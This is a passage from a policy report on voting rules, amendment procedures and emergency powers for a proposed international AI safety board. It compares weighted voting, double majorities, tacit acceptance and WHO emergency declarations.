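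Many international bodies seldom vote. Lockwood Payton (2010) notes that almost all international bodies have formal voting rules but often decide by other means, such as consensus. The formal rule still matters because a government that knows it would lose a vote has little to bargain with.

### Why a share of the votes is not a share of the power

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote can decide the result. The American lawyer John Banzhaf developed it in the 1960s to challenge unequal voting systems. *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968) explains the method, which is to list every possible combination of votes and count those in which a member could change the outcome by changing its own vote.

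The calculation has three steps. List every coalition with enough votes to win. In each one, mark the members whose departure would make it lose, since their votes are decisive. Then divide each member's decisive votes by the total for all members:

power share of a member = its decisive votes ÷ all members' decisive votes

Suppose an AI board gives the United States 75 votes, China 15 and all non-developer states together 10, in line with the UN panel's figures for computing power. Assume the non-developer states always vote the same way. The table shows what happens as the required majority rises, with decisive members in bold.

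| Votes needed | Winning coalitions | Decisive votes: US, China, others | Power shares: US, China, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | **US**; **US** + China; **US** + others; **US** + China + others | 4, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 80 | **US** + **China**; **US** + **others**; **US** + China + others | 3, 1, 1 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| 90 | **US** + **China**; **US** + **China** + others | 2, 2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
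| 95 | **US** + **China** + **others** | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The non-developer states have 10 per cent of the votes in every row, but their power ranges from zero to a third. Raising the requirement from 80 to 90 removes their power, because the United States can win with either partner at 80 but needs China, and only China, at 90. Any requirement from 86 to 90 has this effect, while from 91 upwards all three have a veto. A delegate who supports a higher majority to protect small states could therefore give up her own bloc's influence.

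In the early European Economic Community, Luxembourg had a vote in the Council of Ministers, but it could not change the result on proposals from the European Commission. These proposals needed 12 of the 17 votes. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power* explains that because every other country had an even number of votes, a proposal could never have exactly 11 votes without Luxembourg's.

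Extra votes can make a small member weaker. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations*, describe five members with 12, 16, 16, 16 and 40 votes, where 51 are needed to win. The smallest can help the largest reach 52. If the organisation shares out a quarter of the votes equally to help small members, the totals become 14, 17, 17, 17 and 35. The smallest has gained two votes, but no coalition needs it any more, because it and the largest now have only 49 and the three middle members have 51 without it. O'Neill and Peleg say such cases are unlikely in large organisations.

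The Banzhaf index treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, as if each government tossed a coin. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* challenges this kind of measure. Banzhaf wrote that he was measuring the power built into the rules, not anyone's actual influence in a particular vote. For example, a country that depends on American cloud services may have a decisive vote but be afraid to use it. The index is most useful for finding rules under which a member can never cast a decisive vote.

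### The IMF and the American veto

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, has 191 members. Basic votes are divided equally among them and make up 5.502 per cent of all votes, according to Kurz's *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (2016). Each member also has one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights in its quota, which is its financial stake in the Fund. Special drawing rights are the Fund's unit of account, valued against five major currencies.

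Most IMF decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast. Some need 70 per cent of all votes, and the most important, such as changing the quotas, need 85 per cent. Amending the Fund's founding treaty requires the agreement of three fifths of the members, together holding 85 per cent of the votes.

Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, reports that the United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes. The other 190 members together have 83.51 per cent, so they cannot reach 85 per cent without the United States. No other country can block a decision alone, since Japan and China have only about 6 per cent each, but groups of countries can. Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium together have just over 15 per cent.

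The United States has used this position to delay a reform that most other members wanted. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a package that would move votes towards emerging economies such as China and India. Part of it required a treaty amendment, which the US Congress held up until December 2015. The changes took effect the following month.

American power, as measured by the Banzhaf index, is greatest when the required majority is low. Petróczy calculates that the United States has 23.26 per cent of the power under a simple majority, well above its share of votes, but only 2.90 per cent under the 85 per cent rule. Japan, China and Germany also have 2.90 per cent under that rule, although none of them has a veto. Few coalitions reach 85 per cent, and most of those only just do, so losing any large member usually defeats them. The index therefore barely distinguishes a country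 that can always block a decision from one that can nearly always block it if enough others also refuse. Negotiators designing an AI board would need to check separately which states can help pass a decision and which can stop one.

An 85 per cent rule also makes agreement much harder. By Kurz's count, about one in 87,000 of the possible coalitions among the IMF's 188 members in 2016 could meet it. Under a simple majority, about half would win. The IMF still passes important reforms because governments do not vote at random. Petróczy finds that a requirement of 58 or 59 per cent would bring each country's power closest to its share of the votes. It would also end the American veto.

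### Counting states and money at the Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in developing countries. Its Council has 32 members: 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Most represent constituencies. If the Council cannot reach consensus, a member can call for a formal vote, and the GEF counts the result twice:

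1. The countries in favour must make up at least 60 per cent of all participating countries.
2. They must also have provided at least 60 per cent of total contributions.

A proposal fails if it misses either target. Developing countries can block it because they are far more than 40 per cent of the participants. A few of the largest donors can also block it because together they have given more than 40 per cent of the money, but none has given enough to do so alone. Council members can divide their constituency's votes according to each country's wishes, which an IMF director cannot do.

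Like the Global Fund's voting rule, the GEF's rule makes donors and recipients depend on each other. But the GEF does not have to sort countries into two groups, because it counts every country in both majorities. A similar rule on an AI board would avoid an argument about whether France should vote as a frontier state if one of its companies trained a larger model.

The cost is that a small group with most of the money can defeat nearly everyone else. O'Neill and Peleg found an early example in seventeenth-century Moravia, where a Jewish community required a majority of both its members and their contributions. Forty of its 45 members backed a candidate for a synagogue post, but the five opponents, a rich man and his relatives, paid 60 per cent of the dues. Rabbi Menahem Mendel Krochmal upheld the rule. O'Neill and Peleg recommend requiring only half of each count, which by their calculations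 would block only slightly more than an ordinary majority vote. Raising both requirements, as the GEF does, favours leaving things as they are. (The Montreal Protocol on ozone also uses a double majority, for tightening its limits.)

A GEF-style rule based on computing power could leave China with no voting power. Suppose a decision needed 60 per cent of states and 60 per cent of computing power. It could not meet the computing requirement without the United States, or the state requirement without the non-developer states. If the non-developer states voted as one, they and the United States would each have half the Banzhaf power and China would have none, so Beijing would have little reason to join. Raising the computing requirement to 86 per cent would give China a veto too, but every decision would then need the agreement of Washington, Beijing and a large majority of other governments.

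### The chambers of the International Seabed Authority

A treaty can also give particular interests a veto without weighting anyone's vote. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Several industrial countries, including the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy, rejected the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provided for the Authority (Braeuninger and Koenig 2000). Negotiators had already disagreed in 1979 over how many opponents it should take to block a decision, with developed countries wanting a small group to be enough and developing countries wanting to require a larger one (Zamora).

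The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reserved some of the 36 seats on the International Seabed Authority's Council for groups of states with particular interests in mining. An agreement adopted in July 1994 turned these groups into chambers that could block decisions.

| Chamber | Members | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Largest consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | 3 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
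| Major exporters of the same minerals from land | 4 | 3 |
| Developing states elected for special interests or by region | Varies | More than half |

Six states hold seats for special interests, such as those of landlocked or island countries, and another 18 hold seats allocated by region. The developing states among these 24 form one chamber. Any developed states among them vote in the full Council but belong to no chamber.

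The Council first tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, most important decisions pass only if two thirds of the votes cast are in favour and no chamber has a majority opposed. Three large investors can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support, and the developing states can block one that every industrial country wants.

The 1994 agreement made other concessions to industrial states. It guaranteed the United States a seat among the consumers if it joined, reserved places on a finance committee for the largest contributors, and removed production limits and compulsory transfers of mining technology. Germany, Italy and Britain then joined, though the United States still has not. Because these changes came as a package, the new memberships cannot be attributed to the chambers alone.

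Bräuninger used models of voting behaviour to compare the Council's likely decisions from 1996 to 2002 with those it would likely have made without chambers. Decisions made with chambers were more likely to be stable. This supports using chambers where groups have lasting, distinct interests, but the comparison rests on predicted decisions because no Council without chambers existed.

Regional chambers would work poorly for AI. Under the twelve-seat allocation in the previous section, Eastern Europe's only member could veto any decision alone, while an African veto would require three of the region's four members. A single chamber of all twelve non-developer members would avoid this imbalance, because a veto would require seven of them to object.

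The United States and China would presumably want a chamber of their own, and their power to block decisions would depend on its voting rule. If a decision fails only when a majority of a chamber opposes it, as at the Seabed Authority, both countries must object to stop it. China could then vote with the twelve for a restriction that falls mainly on American companies, and the United States could not block it. If a decision instead needs a majority in favour in each chamber, either country can veto it alone. The United States would probably insist on this second rule.

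### What happens when a vote fails

Requiring a large majority helps whoever prefers what happens if the vote fails. Suppose the fourteen board members have equal votes and ten are needed to change a threshold. If this rule applies to loosening the threshold, any five members can keep the stricter level, which protects people whom a dangerous model might harm. If it applies to tightening the threshold, any five can keep the looser level, which protects developers.

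The Seabed Authority applies a rule of this kind in favour of mining. When its technical commission recommends a company's plan to explore or mine an area, the Council can reject the plan only with two thirds of the votes cast and a majority in every chamber. Two of the four investor states can therefore prevent rejection by voting against it. If the Council does nothing for a set period, normally 60 days, the plan takes effect. An AI board that copied this rule would let a developer release a model unless a broad majority voted to stop it. A board can also make approval harder than refusal, as the Global Fund does with its separate rules for paying and refusing grants.

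Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, when voters choose between two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. May's theorem is a standard objection to supermajority rules, which do not treat the options alike. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* accepts that these rules favour one outcome but replies that the preference simply needs a justification.

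Requiring a larger majority to loosen an AI threshold than to tighten it could be justified because opponents of loosening may have more to lose. A month's delay costs a developer revenue and gives its competitors time, but a release that helps criminals shut down hospitals could kill people, and no later vote could undo that. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* argues that the required majority should rise with how strongly a decision is likely to affect its opponents. In its experiments, people choosing voting rules did raise the majority as the stakes for opponents rose, but not by enough to protect minorities adequately.

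Developers can reasonably reply that delay can also cause harm, for example if a hospital has to wait for a model that would find flaws in its software before criminals do. Early thresholds may turn out to be too strict, and five members could then keep one in force long after the evidence had changed. Not every non-developer state would favour caution either, since some, such as the United Arab Emirates, stand to lose business from a delay. A modest difference, such as eight votes to tighten a threshold and nine to loosen it, would reduce the risk of keeping an outdated threshold while still giving potential victims some protection.

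Someone would have to decide whether a proposal tightens or loosens the rules. A revision might require stricter safeguards against biological weapons but allow more capable hacking tools, and its sponsors would call it a tightening. The board could treat a proposal as loosening if it would permit the release of any model that the existing rules would restrict, or it could require a separate vote on each part.

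A threshold can also become looser without a vote. California's threshold, for example, stays at 10^26 operations while better training methods let developers produce the same abilities with less computation. If tightening the threshold requires a supermajority, developers gain by waiting.

Dixon and Holden (2009) show in *Amending the Constitution* that a fixed supermajority becomes harder to reach as the number of voters grows. If each member were equally likely to vote yes or no, a two-thirds proposal would pass about 19 per cent of the time on a board of 12 but only 5 per cent of the time on a board of 30. Enlarging a board therefore favours whichever outcome it has chosen as the default when a proposal fails. A board that admits more members should reconsider its required majorities as well as its seats.

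### What the weights could be based on

Zamora quotes the view that weighted voting is most common where the weights can follow one measurable quantity closely related to the organisation's main work. The volume of coffee traded, for example, works well for a coffee agreement. No single quantity fits an AI board as well, because the countries that build the models are mostly different from those that face the risks.

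**Computing power** is the measure easiest to relate to AI development, but using it to weight votes would give most of them to the states the board is supposed to restrain. If votes followed the location of data centres, companies could also shift votes between governments by choosing where to build. The United Arab Emirates, for example, would gain votes by hosting American companies. Counting by ownership would avoid this but increase the American share. Under either method, countries would have a reason to disclose secret clusters, because undisclosed ones would earn no votes, but they would also gain votes by building more.

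Weights based on computing power would go out of date within a few years. The IMF's voting rules became outdated too, though its field changes more slowly. O'Neill and Peleg report that basic votes, which members share equally, fell from about 11 per cent of the IMF's total in 1946 to about 2 per cent by 2000, because their number stayed fixed while quotas grew. The IMF has since fixed the percentage instead, and an AI board could do the same for its own basic votes.

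**Population** changes slowly and reflects how many people a decision could affect. Weighting votes by population would give India and China between 17 and 18 per cent each and the United States about 4 per cent, which the US government would be very unlikely to accept. Governments would also have a motive to inflate their figures. Nigeria has not completed a census since 2006, and its politicians have long fought over census results because the results affect the distribution of money and seats. The board could use UN estimates, but these still depend partly on national data.

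The EU's Council of Ministers limits the dominance of large countries by counting states as well as people. Most of its decisions need 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Another option is to weight votes by the square root of population. India has roughly 3,700 times as many people as Iceland but would have only about 61 times as many votes. Petróczy reviews research that supports this approach when people within a country have unrelated interests. The approach fits less well when they share an interest, as they might if an attack shut down the national electricity grid. The same research then favours proportional weights if the aim is the greatest total benefit, or equal weights if the aim is an equal expected benefit for each person.

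Weighting votes by **exposure** to harm best matches the reason non-developer states claim a share of authority, but exposure is the hardest criterion to measure. An index might include the age of hospital software, the number of connected power stations and the capacity of laboratories to detect an outbreak. Many governments lack these data, and each would want the index to emphasise its own weaknesses. A state that updated its neglected systems would lose votes. The index would also need revising whenever the main danger shifted, for example from cyberattacks to biological weapons. Publishing the evidence behind it could show attackers which countries were most vulnerable.

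Giving the non-developer members equal votes would avoid this measurement, but Iceland would count for as much as India. Equal votes would also make small states attractive targets for vote-buying. Eldar, in *Vote-Trading in International Institutions*, points out that poor countries have more reason to sell their votes because a payment is usually worth more to them. Under a double majority of states and computing power, the United States would already meet the computing-power requirement by itself, and it could concentrate its offers on the governments it needed for a majority of states.

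## Adopting and revising thresholds: tacit acceptance, objection and opt-out

A board's vote has little effect if every government must then ratify the result, often through its national parliament. Most treaties require ratification for amendments, and it takes years. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted changes to its founding convention on 15 November 1979. They came into force on 10 November 1984, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to articles 17, 18, 20 and 51 of the Convention*. On that schedule, an amendment adopted in December 2023, when OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, would take effect in December 2028.

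Tests of AI systems go out of date much faster. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so a threshold based on that test's score would not distinguish Astra from a far more dangerous successor. Voluntary standards are slow too. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that the International Organization for Standardization typically revises a standard every five years, though its committees can start sooner. The paper rates a globally inclusive process as legitimate but slow, and suggests that safety thresholds would suit a smaller group made up of the EU and ten like-minded countries, none of which is in Africa or Latin America.

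A treaty can avoid this choice between speed and breadth by binding its members to a change unless they object. A government that does nothing is then bound by the change, whereas under ratification it would not be. A ministry with three staff could miss the deadline to object, for example, and a weaker threshold would then apply to its country. It therefore matters a great deal who may object, and whether an objection stops the change for everyone or only for the objector.

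### Adjusting the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can tighten those limits by "adjustment", which needs no ratification. The procedure, set out in UNEP's *Article 2*, the UN Environment Programme's copy of the text, has four steps:

1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
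2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they can vote. The proposal needs two thirds of all those voting, including a majority of the developing countries that qualify for easier terms and a majority of the other parties.
4. The decision binds every party, normally six months after official notice of it goes out.

The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most of them bound every party from 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). A party that dislikes an adjustment cannot opt out of it without leaving the Protocol.

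An amendment agreed in London in 1990 introduced the requirement for a majority in each group. In UNEP's copy of the original 1987 text, the two thirds instead had to represent at least half of total consumption of the chemicals, so the heaviest users could block a decision. China and India, which had stayed out, joined in 1991 and 1992. The London meeting also created a fund to pay for developing countries' switch to other chemicals, so the voting change does not by itself explain why they joined.

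In practice the parties have made their adjustments by consensus. In 2007, for example, they moved the date by which developing countries must largely stop using chemicals called HCFCs from 2040 to 2030. Adjustments can cover only chemicals already in the treaty. To add a new family, HFCs, the parties needed a full amendment, which they adopted in 2016 and the United States ratified in 2022.

### Tacit acceptance at the IMO

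The IMO adopted tacit acceptance after ratification had failed. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea, but none gathered enough acceptances to enter into force, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Under the 1974 convention, an amendment to most of the technical annexes takes effect unless it is opposed by more than a third of governments, or by governments that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Such amendments now generally take 18 to 24 months.

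MARPOL, the IMO's treaty on pollution from ships, works in a similar way:

1. A committee adopts the amendment by two thirds of the parties voting.
2. Governments have ten months to object.
3. Objections from a third of the parties, or from parties with half of the world's tonnage, stop the amendment for everyone.
4. Otherwise it enters into force six months later, 16 months after adoption.

A government that objects to a rule change is not bound by it, even if too few others object to block it, but ports in other countries still apply the new rules to that government's ships when they visit. The EU could similarly apply a threshold to American AI models if the United States opted out, though only to models sold in Europe.

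Counting by tonnage gives a few small countries great weight. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register well over 40 per cent of the world's shipping by capacity, most of it foreign-owned. An AI treaty that counted by computing power instead would let the United States reject any amendment alone.

### Objecting with reasons in the South Pacific

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) lets any member object, but makes objection demanding. Its commission sets yearly catch limits for jack mackerel and divides them among the members. A member that disagrees must:

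1. object within 60 days of being told of the decision;
2. show that the decision discriminates against it without justification, or conflicts with the organisation's convention or the law of the sea;
3. adopt a measure of its own that is "equivalent in effect";
4. defend both before a panel of three, one chosen by the objector, one by the commission's chair and the third by agreement between them.

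Ecuador tried this in 2018, and the SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2018) gives the timetable. The commission divided the year's catch on 3 February, and Ecuador objected to its share on 28 March. Forming the panel took 28 days, partly because Ecuador's first nominee could not accept. The panel heard the case in The Hague on 23 May and reported on 5 June, 69 days after the objection and more than five months into the fishing year. It found the measure consistent with the convention and other relevant international law, according to a summary from the University of British Columbia.

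Russia did better when it objected in 2013 to the commission giving it no share. The case, described in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Review Panel issues ruling in first ever proceedings* (2013), took 77 days from objection to findings. The panel concluded that leaving Russia out was unjustifiable discrimination, and later measures gave it a share. The procedure can therefore change outcomes, although Russia is not a weak state. In 2023, a third panel took 82 days to review another Russian objection.

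The duty to offer an equivalent measure keeps a state from simply refusing, but it is hard to meet in fisheries. If Ecuador catches more, either someone else must catch less or the total catch rises. The duty should be easier to meet for AI, since a country that proposes a better test for cyberattack capability takes nothing away from anyone else.

| | Montreal adjustment | MARPOL amendment | SPRFMO decision |
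|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for objection | None after adoption | 10 months | 60 days |
| Who can stop it for everyone | Half of either group, or a third of all voters, by withholding support at adoption | A third of the parties, or half of world tonnage | Nobody by objecting |
| What binds a lone objector | The adjustment | The old rule | Its own equivalent measure, if the panel accepts it |

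### The net-zero vote

In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. The framework would set a standard for ships' fuel and charge ships whose emissions exceed it, with part of the money going to developing countries. Island states had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions and regarded the framework as a compromise, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The committee still had to adopt the framework formally, and called a special session for 14 to 17 October to do so.

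The United States, which had left the April talks, threatened a week before the October vote to punish countries that supported the framework. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) lists sanctions, port fees, visa restrictions and limits on access to American ports among the measures under consideration. Blueconomy's *Shipping, l'Imo rinvia ancora la tassa globale sulle emissioni delle navi* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that some threats could hurt Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the states with the most weight in the tonnage count.

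At the session, the United States also asked the committee to drop tacit acceptance for this amendment, so that two thirds of the parties would have to accept it in writing. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reported that most governments that spoke wanted to keep the existing rule. China, which had backed the framework a day earlier, appeared to side with the United States on this point.

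The committee never voted on either question. On the last morning Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. The motion needed a simple majority, so it would have failed if four of its supporters had voted against it. Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) found that some of the 57 had supported the framework in April.

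The extra year did not produce an agreement. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework was still largely intact in early September 2026. But five days of talks in November, with nearly 1,400 registered participants, ended without an agreed text. The IMO then used 4 December, the day reserved for the adoption vote, for the committee's ordinary session. Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make later work harder, according to Gao (2026) in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*.

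The committee instead approved the outline of a weaker text. Carbon Brief explains that companies could invest in their own projects, possibly at a profit, rather than pay into the fund. The rules would start in 2029 instead of 2027, and ships would have to comply from 2030. *ΙΜΟ* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, notes that significant changes must circulate for six months before adoption, so even if governments approve the new text in April 2027, they cannot adopt it before October. Tonga has warned that the outline only postpones the main disputes, and Tuvalu has threatened to go to the International Court of Justice.

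American pressure was probably not the only cause. Greece and Cyprus, which have large fleets, abstained in October 2025, and Singapore said the IMO needed more time. The margin was narrow enough that any of several explanations could account for it. But the case shows a gap in tacit acceptance, which protects an amendment only after it is adopted. The opponents stopped the committee from voting on the amendment, so they never had to collect objections from a third of the parties.

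An AI treaty could narrow this gap by requiring the same majority to postpone a vote as to adopt the proposal, and by limiting postponements to 14 days. No rule can make a threatened government vote yes. A secret ballot might help it resist the threat, but would also hide its vote from its own citizens.

### What goes in the treaty and what goes in the annex

In November 2026, several delegations opposed to the framework further argued that compulsory payments fell outside the MARPOL annex altogether, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). An AI treaty should therefore state exactly what its annex may contain. It would describe the harm in its main text, which changes only by ratification, and the tests for that harm in the annex, which changes by tacit acceptance.

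| Treaty | Technical annex |
|---|---|
| Harm level, such as the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help | The systems to attack in tests, how hardened they must be and how many a model must break into |
| Red lines | The evidence that shows a model has crossed one |
| Who decides, and by what majority | The number of test runs, the computing power for each and whether safeguards are switched off |
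| The subjects the annex may cover | Scores and expiry dates |

Non-developer states would need a vote on the annex as well as the treaty. If an amendment to the annex raises the threshold from breaking into three systems to breaking into thirty, more dangerous models become easier to release even though the treaty stays the same.

New dangers are another reason to define harm broadly. If the treaty named only cyberattacks and biological weapons, covering any other danger would require an amendment that states must ratify, as adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol did. A treaty that covered any ability to disable essential services in several countries would let the board add tests for new dangers through the annex. Frontier states could fairly object that this gives the board open-ended powers. Requiring a larger majority to add a category than to update a test would partly address that concern.

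### A clause for suspensive objection

A suspensive objection delays a decision or forces its review but cannot block it permanently. The clause below combines the Montreal Protocol's rule against individual opt-outs with SPRFMO's requirement that objectors give reasons and propose an alternative.

> The Board may amend the Technical Annex, and the secretariat notifies all members on the day of adoption. An amendment binds every member 30 days after notification, unless at least 20 non-developer states from at least two regions object before then. The objectors must state the harm they expect and propose a test or score that protects against it at least as well. Their objection suspends an amendment that loosens a threshold, but an amendment that tightens a threshold takes effect on day 30 while the review continues. Three experts from a standing list review the amendment and report within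 45 days of the end of the objection period. The Board then has 15 days to confirm, change or withdraw the amendment, and must answer the objectors in writing. The objectors cannot suspend the result again. A suspended amendment lapses if the Board does not act in time. Each entry in the Annex expires 12 months after it takes effect. If the Board has not replaced it, a developer may release a model only after showing independent experts that the model is below the harm level in the treaty.

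Twenty states are about a tenth of the 191 without frontier developers. A lower number would make objections routine, and a higher one would be hard to reach in 30 days. Most of the twenty could not write an alternative test themselves and would need a shared advisory office or evaluation institute to draft it.

Ecuador's panel took 41 days once its members were appointed, so 45 days is realistic. A standing list of panelists would save most of the four weeks it took to form the panel. The Board would have until day 90 to settle the matter, so a sudden danger would need temporary measures in the meantime.

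Without the distinction in the fourth paragraph, the United Arab Emirates and 19 other non-developer states could delay a stricter test for two months to protect their own AI business. Frontier states would still have their votes on the Board but would not get this right to delay.

The expiry date is meant to change who benefits from delay. At the IMO, adjournment left ships free of the new charge, as opponents wanted. Under the sixth paragraph, by contrast, a frontier state that blocked a replacement test would leave its own developers having to prove each model safe without an agreed method. SPRFMO's catch limits show that members can renegotiate technical limits every year, though not always amicably.

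Developers could answer that Board members who prefer the stricter rule would be just as tempted to refuse every replacement. The experts would therefore need a deadline too, perhaps 14 days from receiving the developer's evidence. Developers would still find it harder to release a model than under an agreed test, and the US government might reject the clause for that reason.

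## Emergency determinations with review afterwards

Settling an objection under the clause proposed above could take 90 days, more than three times as long as the period between OpenAI's first warning about GPT-6 Astra and the model's release. An emergency procedure saves time by letting one official or a small panel impose a measure as soon as an event meets stated criteria. The measure expires on a fixed date unless a wider body confirms it. That body also reviews the decision and can end the measure, amend it or censure the official who ordered it. Non-developer states would give up their say before the decision in return for a strong say afterwards.

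The US government's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models was fast enough for an emergency, but no foreign government had a right to review it. The World Health Organization has a more developed procedure.

### How WHO declares an emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". Dolea (2023), in *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, lists the criteria. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other states through the international spread of disease, and call for a coordinated international response. The procedure has five steps:

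1. A state notifies WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may qualify.
2. If the Director-General believes there is an emergency, he consults that state.
3. If the two still disagree after 48 hours, he must ask an Emergency Committee of outside experts whether the event qualifies. If they agree, he need only ask the committee what to recommend.
4. He makes the final decision, taking into account the state's information, any advice from the committee, the scientific evidence and the risk of disrupting travel and trade.
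5. He issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports. They are not binding, and they expire after three months unless he extends them.

The Director-General picks the committee's members from a standing list, with regard to geographical balance. At least one member is an expert nominated by the affected state. That state can present its case to the committee but cannot ask it to postpone the meeting.

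The provisions for review are much weaker. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the Regulations as governments amended them that year. Temporary recommendations cannot continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. The Assembly meets annually, and every member state has a vote. For longer-lasting measures, the Director-General can propose standing recommendations. A separate Review Committee of experts advises on them, and the Director-General then submits them to the Assembly "for its consideration". But the declaration itself has no expiry date, and the Regulations provide no vote to confirm or overturn it.

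The European Union has a stricter rule for some urgent measures. The European Commission can put them into effect at once, but must submit them to a committee of member states within 14 days. If the committee rejects a measure under the stricter of the two committee procedures, the Commission must repeal it immediately. Otherwise, the measure lapses within six months, unless the law that authorised it sets a different period. An AI body would need a similar rule to give non-developer states a real say after an emergency decision.

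### The pandemic tier

The 2024 amendments, which WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm* confirms took effect in September 2025, added a higher tier called a "pandemic emergency". The Director-General first decides that there is an international emergency, and then whether it also meets the definition of the higher tier. It must be caused by a communicable disease and meet four conditions:

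- it has spread widely in several states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action across whole governments and societies.

Health Policy Watch reported that Helen Clark, who co-chaired an independent review of the response to COVID-19, welcomed the definition. But the new tier adds few obligations of its own. For example, WHO's duty to help countries obtain medicines and vaccines applies in any international emergency.

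### Ebola, COVID-19 and mpox

WHO convened Emergency Committees for ten events between 2009 and mid-2023 and declared an emergency for seven of them. The table compares the timing of four of those declarations with that of the 2026 Ebola emergency.

| Outbreak | Earlier warning or committee meeting | Declaration | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | WHO calls the outbreak "unprecedented", April 2014 | 8 August 2014 | About 4 months |
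| Ebola, eastern Congo | Committee meets, 17 October 2018 | July 2019 | 9 months |
| COVID-19 | Committee meets, 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 8 days |
| Mpox | Committee meets, 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 30 days |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | None before the declaration | 17 May 2026 | Committee meets 2 days later |

In 2014, field staff and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned WHO about Ebola months before it acted. By May 2015 the epidemic had killed more than 11,000 people, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring an emergency. It blamed unreliable data, initial denial by some national authorities, and WHO's reluctance to challenge governments or harm their economies. WHO had also faced criticism for declaring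 an emergency over H1N1 influenza in 2009.

The committee was divided over COVID-19 when it met on 22 January 2020. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, reconvened it the next day and invited Japan, South Korea and Thailand to describe their cases, as China had already done. The committee advised against declaring an emergency, and he accepted its advice. A week later the committee changed its view, and he declared an emergency. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which Clark co-chaired, thought WHO could have acted on 22 January. But it conceded, according to Medical Xpress (2021), that the world "might still have ended up" in much the same position because countries did so little.

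On mpox, the committee first advised against a declaration. At its second meeting, on 21 July 2022, it split, with nine members opposing a declaration and six supporting one. Tedros declared an emergency anyway, 77 days after Britain notified WHO of the first case. It was the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

The WHO Director-General went further in 2026, when he declared an Ebola emergency on 17 May before convening a committee. He had consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda. WHO (2026) records that the committee met two days later and agreed with him. Temporary recommendations followed on 22 May, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). This is the closest precedent for an AI emergency procedure, but it was an easy case because both affected governments cooperated. The quick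 declaration also could not make up for the time during which the virus had spread undetected.

### What the reviews changed

| Recommendation | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An alert level below a full emergency | Ebola panel, 2015; similar proposal from WHO's Review Committee, 2021 | The 2024 amendments added a higher level instead |
| A fund for outbreak response | Ebola panel | WHO created one, and had approved $3.9 million from it for the new Ebola outbreak by 20 May 2026 |
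| Penalties for unjustified travel and trade restrictions | Ebola panel, as an option to examine | The amendments include none |
| Recording disagreements within the Emergency Committee | Review Committee | WHO now reports them without naming members |
| Sharing the committee's evidence with states | Review Committee | WHO must now send states the evidence behind its temporary recommendations |

Transparency reforms have fared better than reforms that would restrict what governments do. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, more than 40 countries imposed restrictions beyond those WHO had recommended. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) doubted that states would accept sanctions for such measures, since WHO and the affected countries had also failed to do their part.

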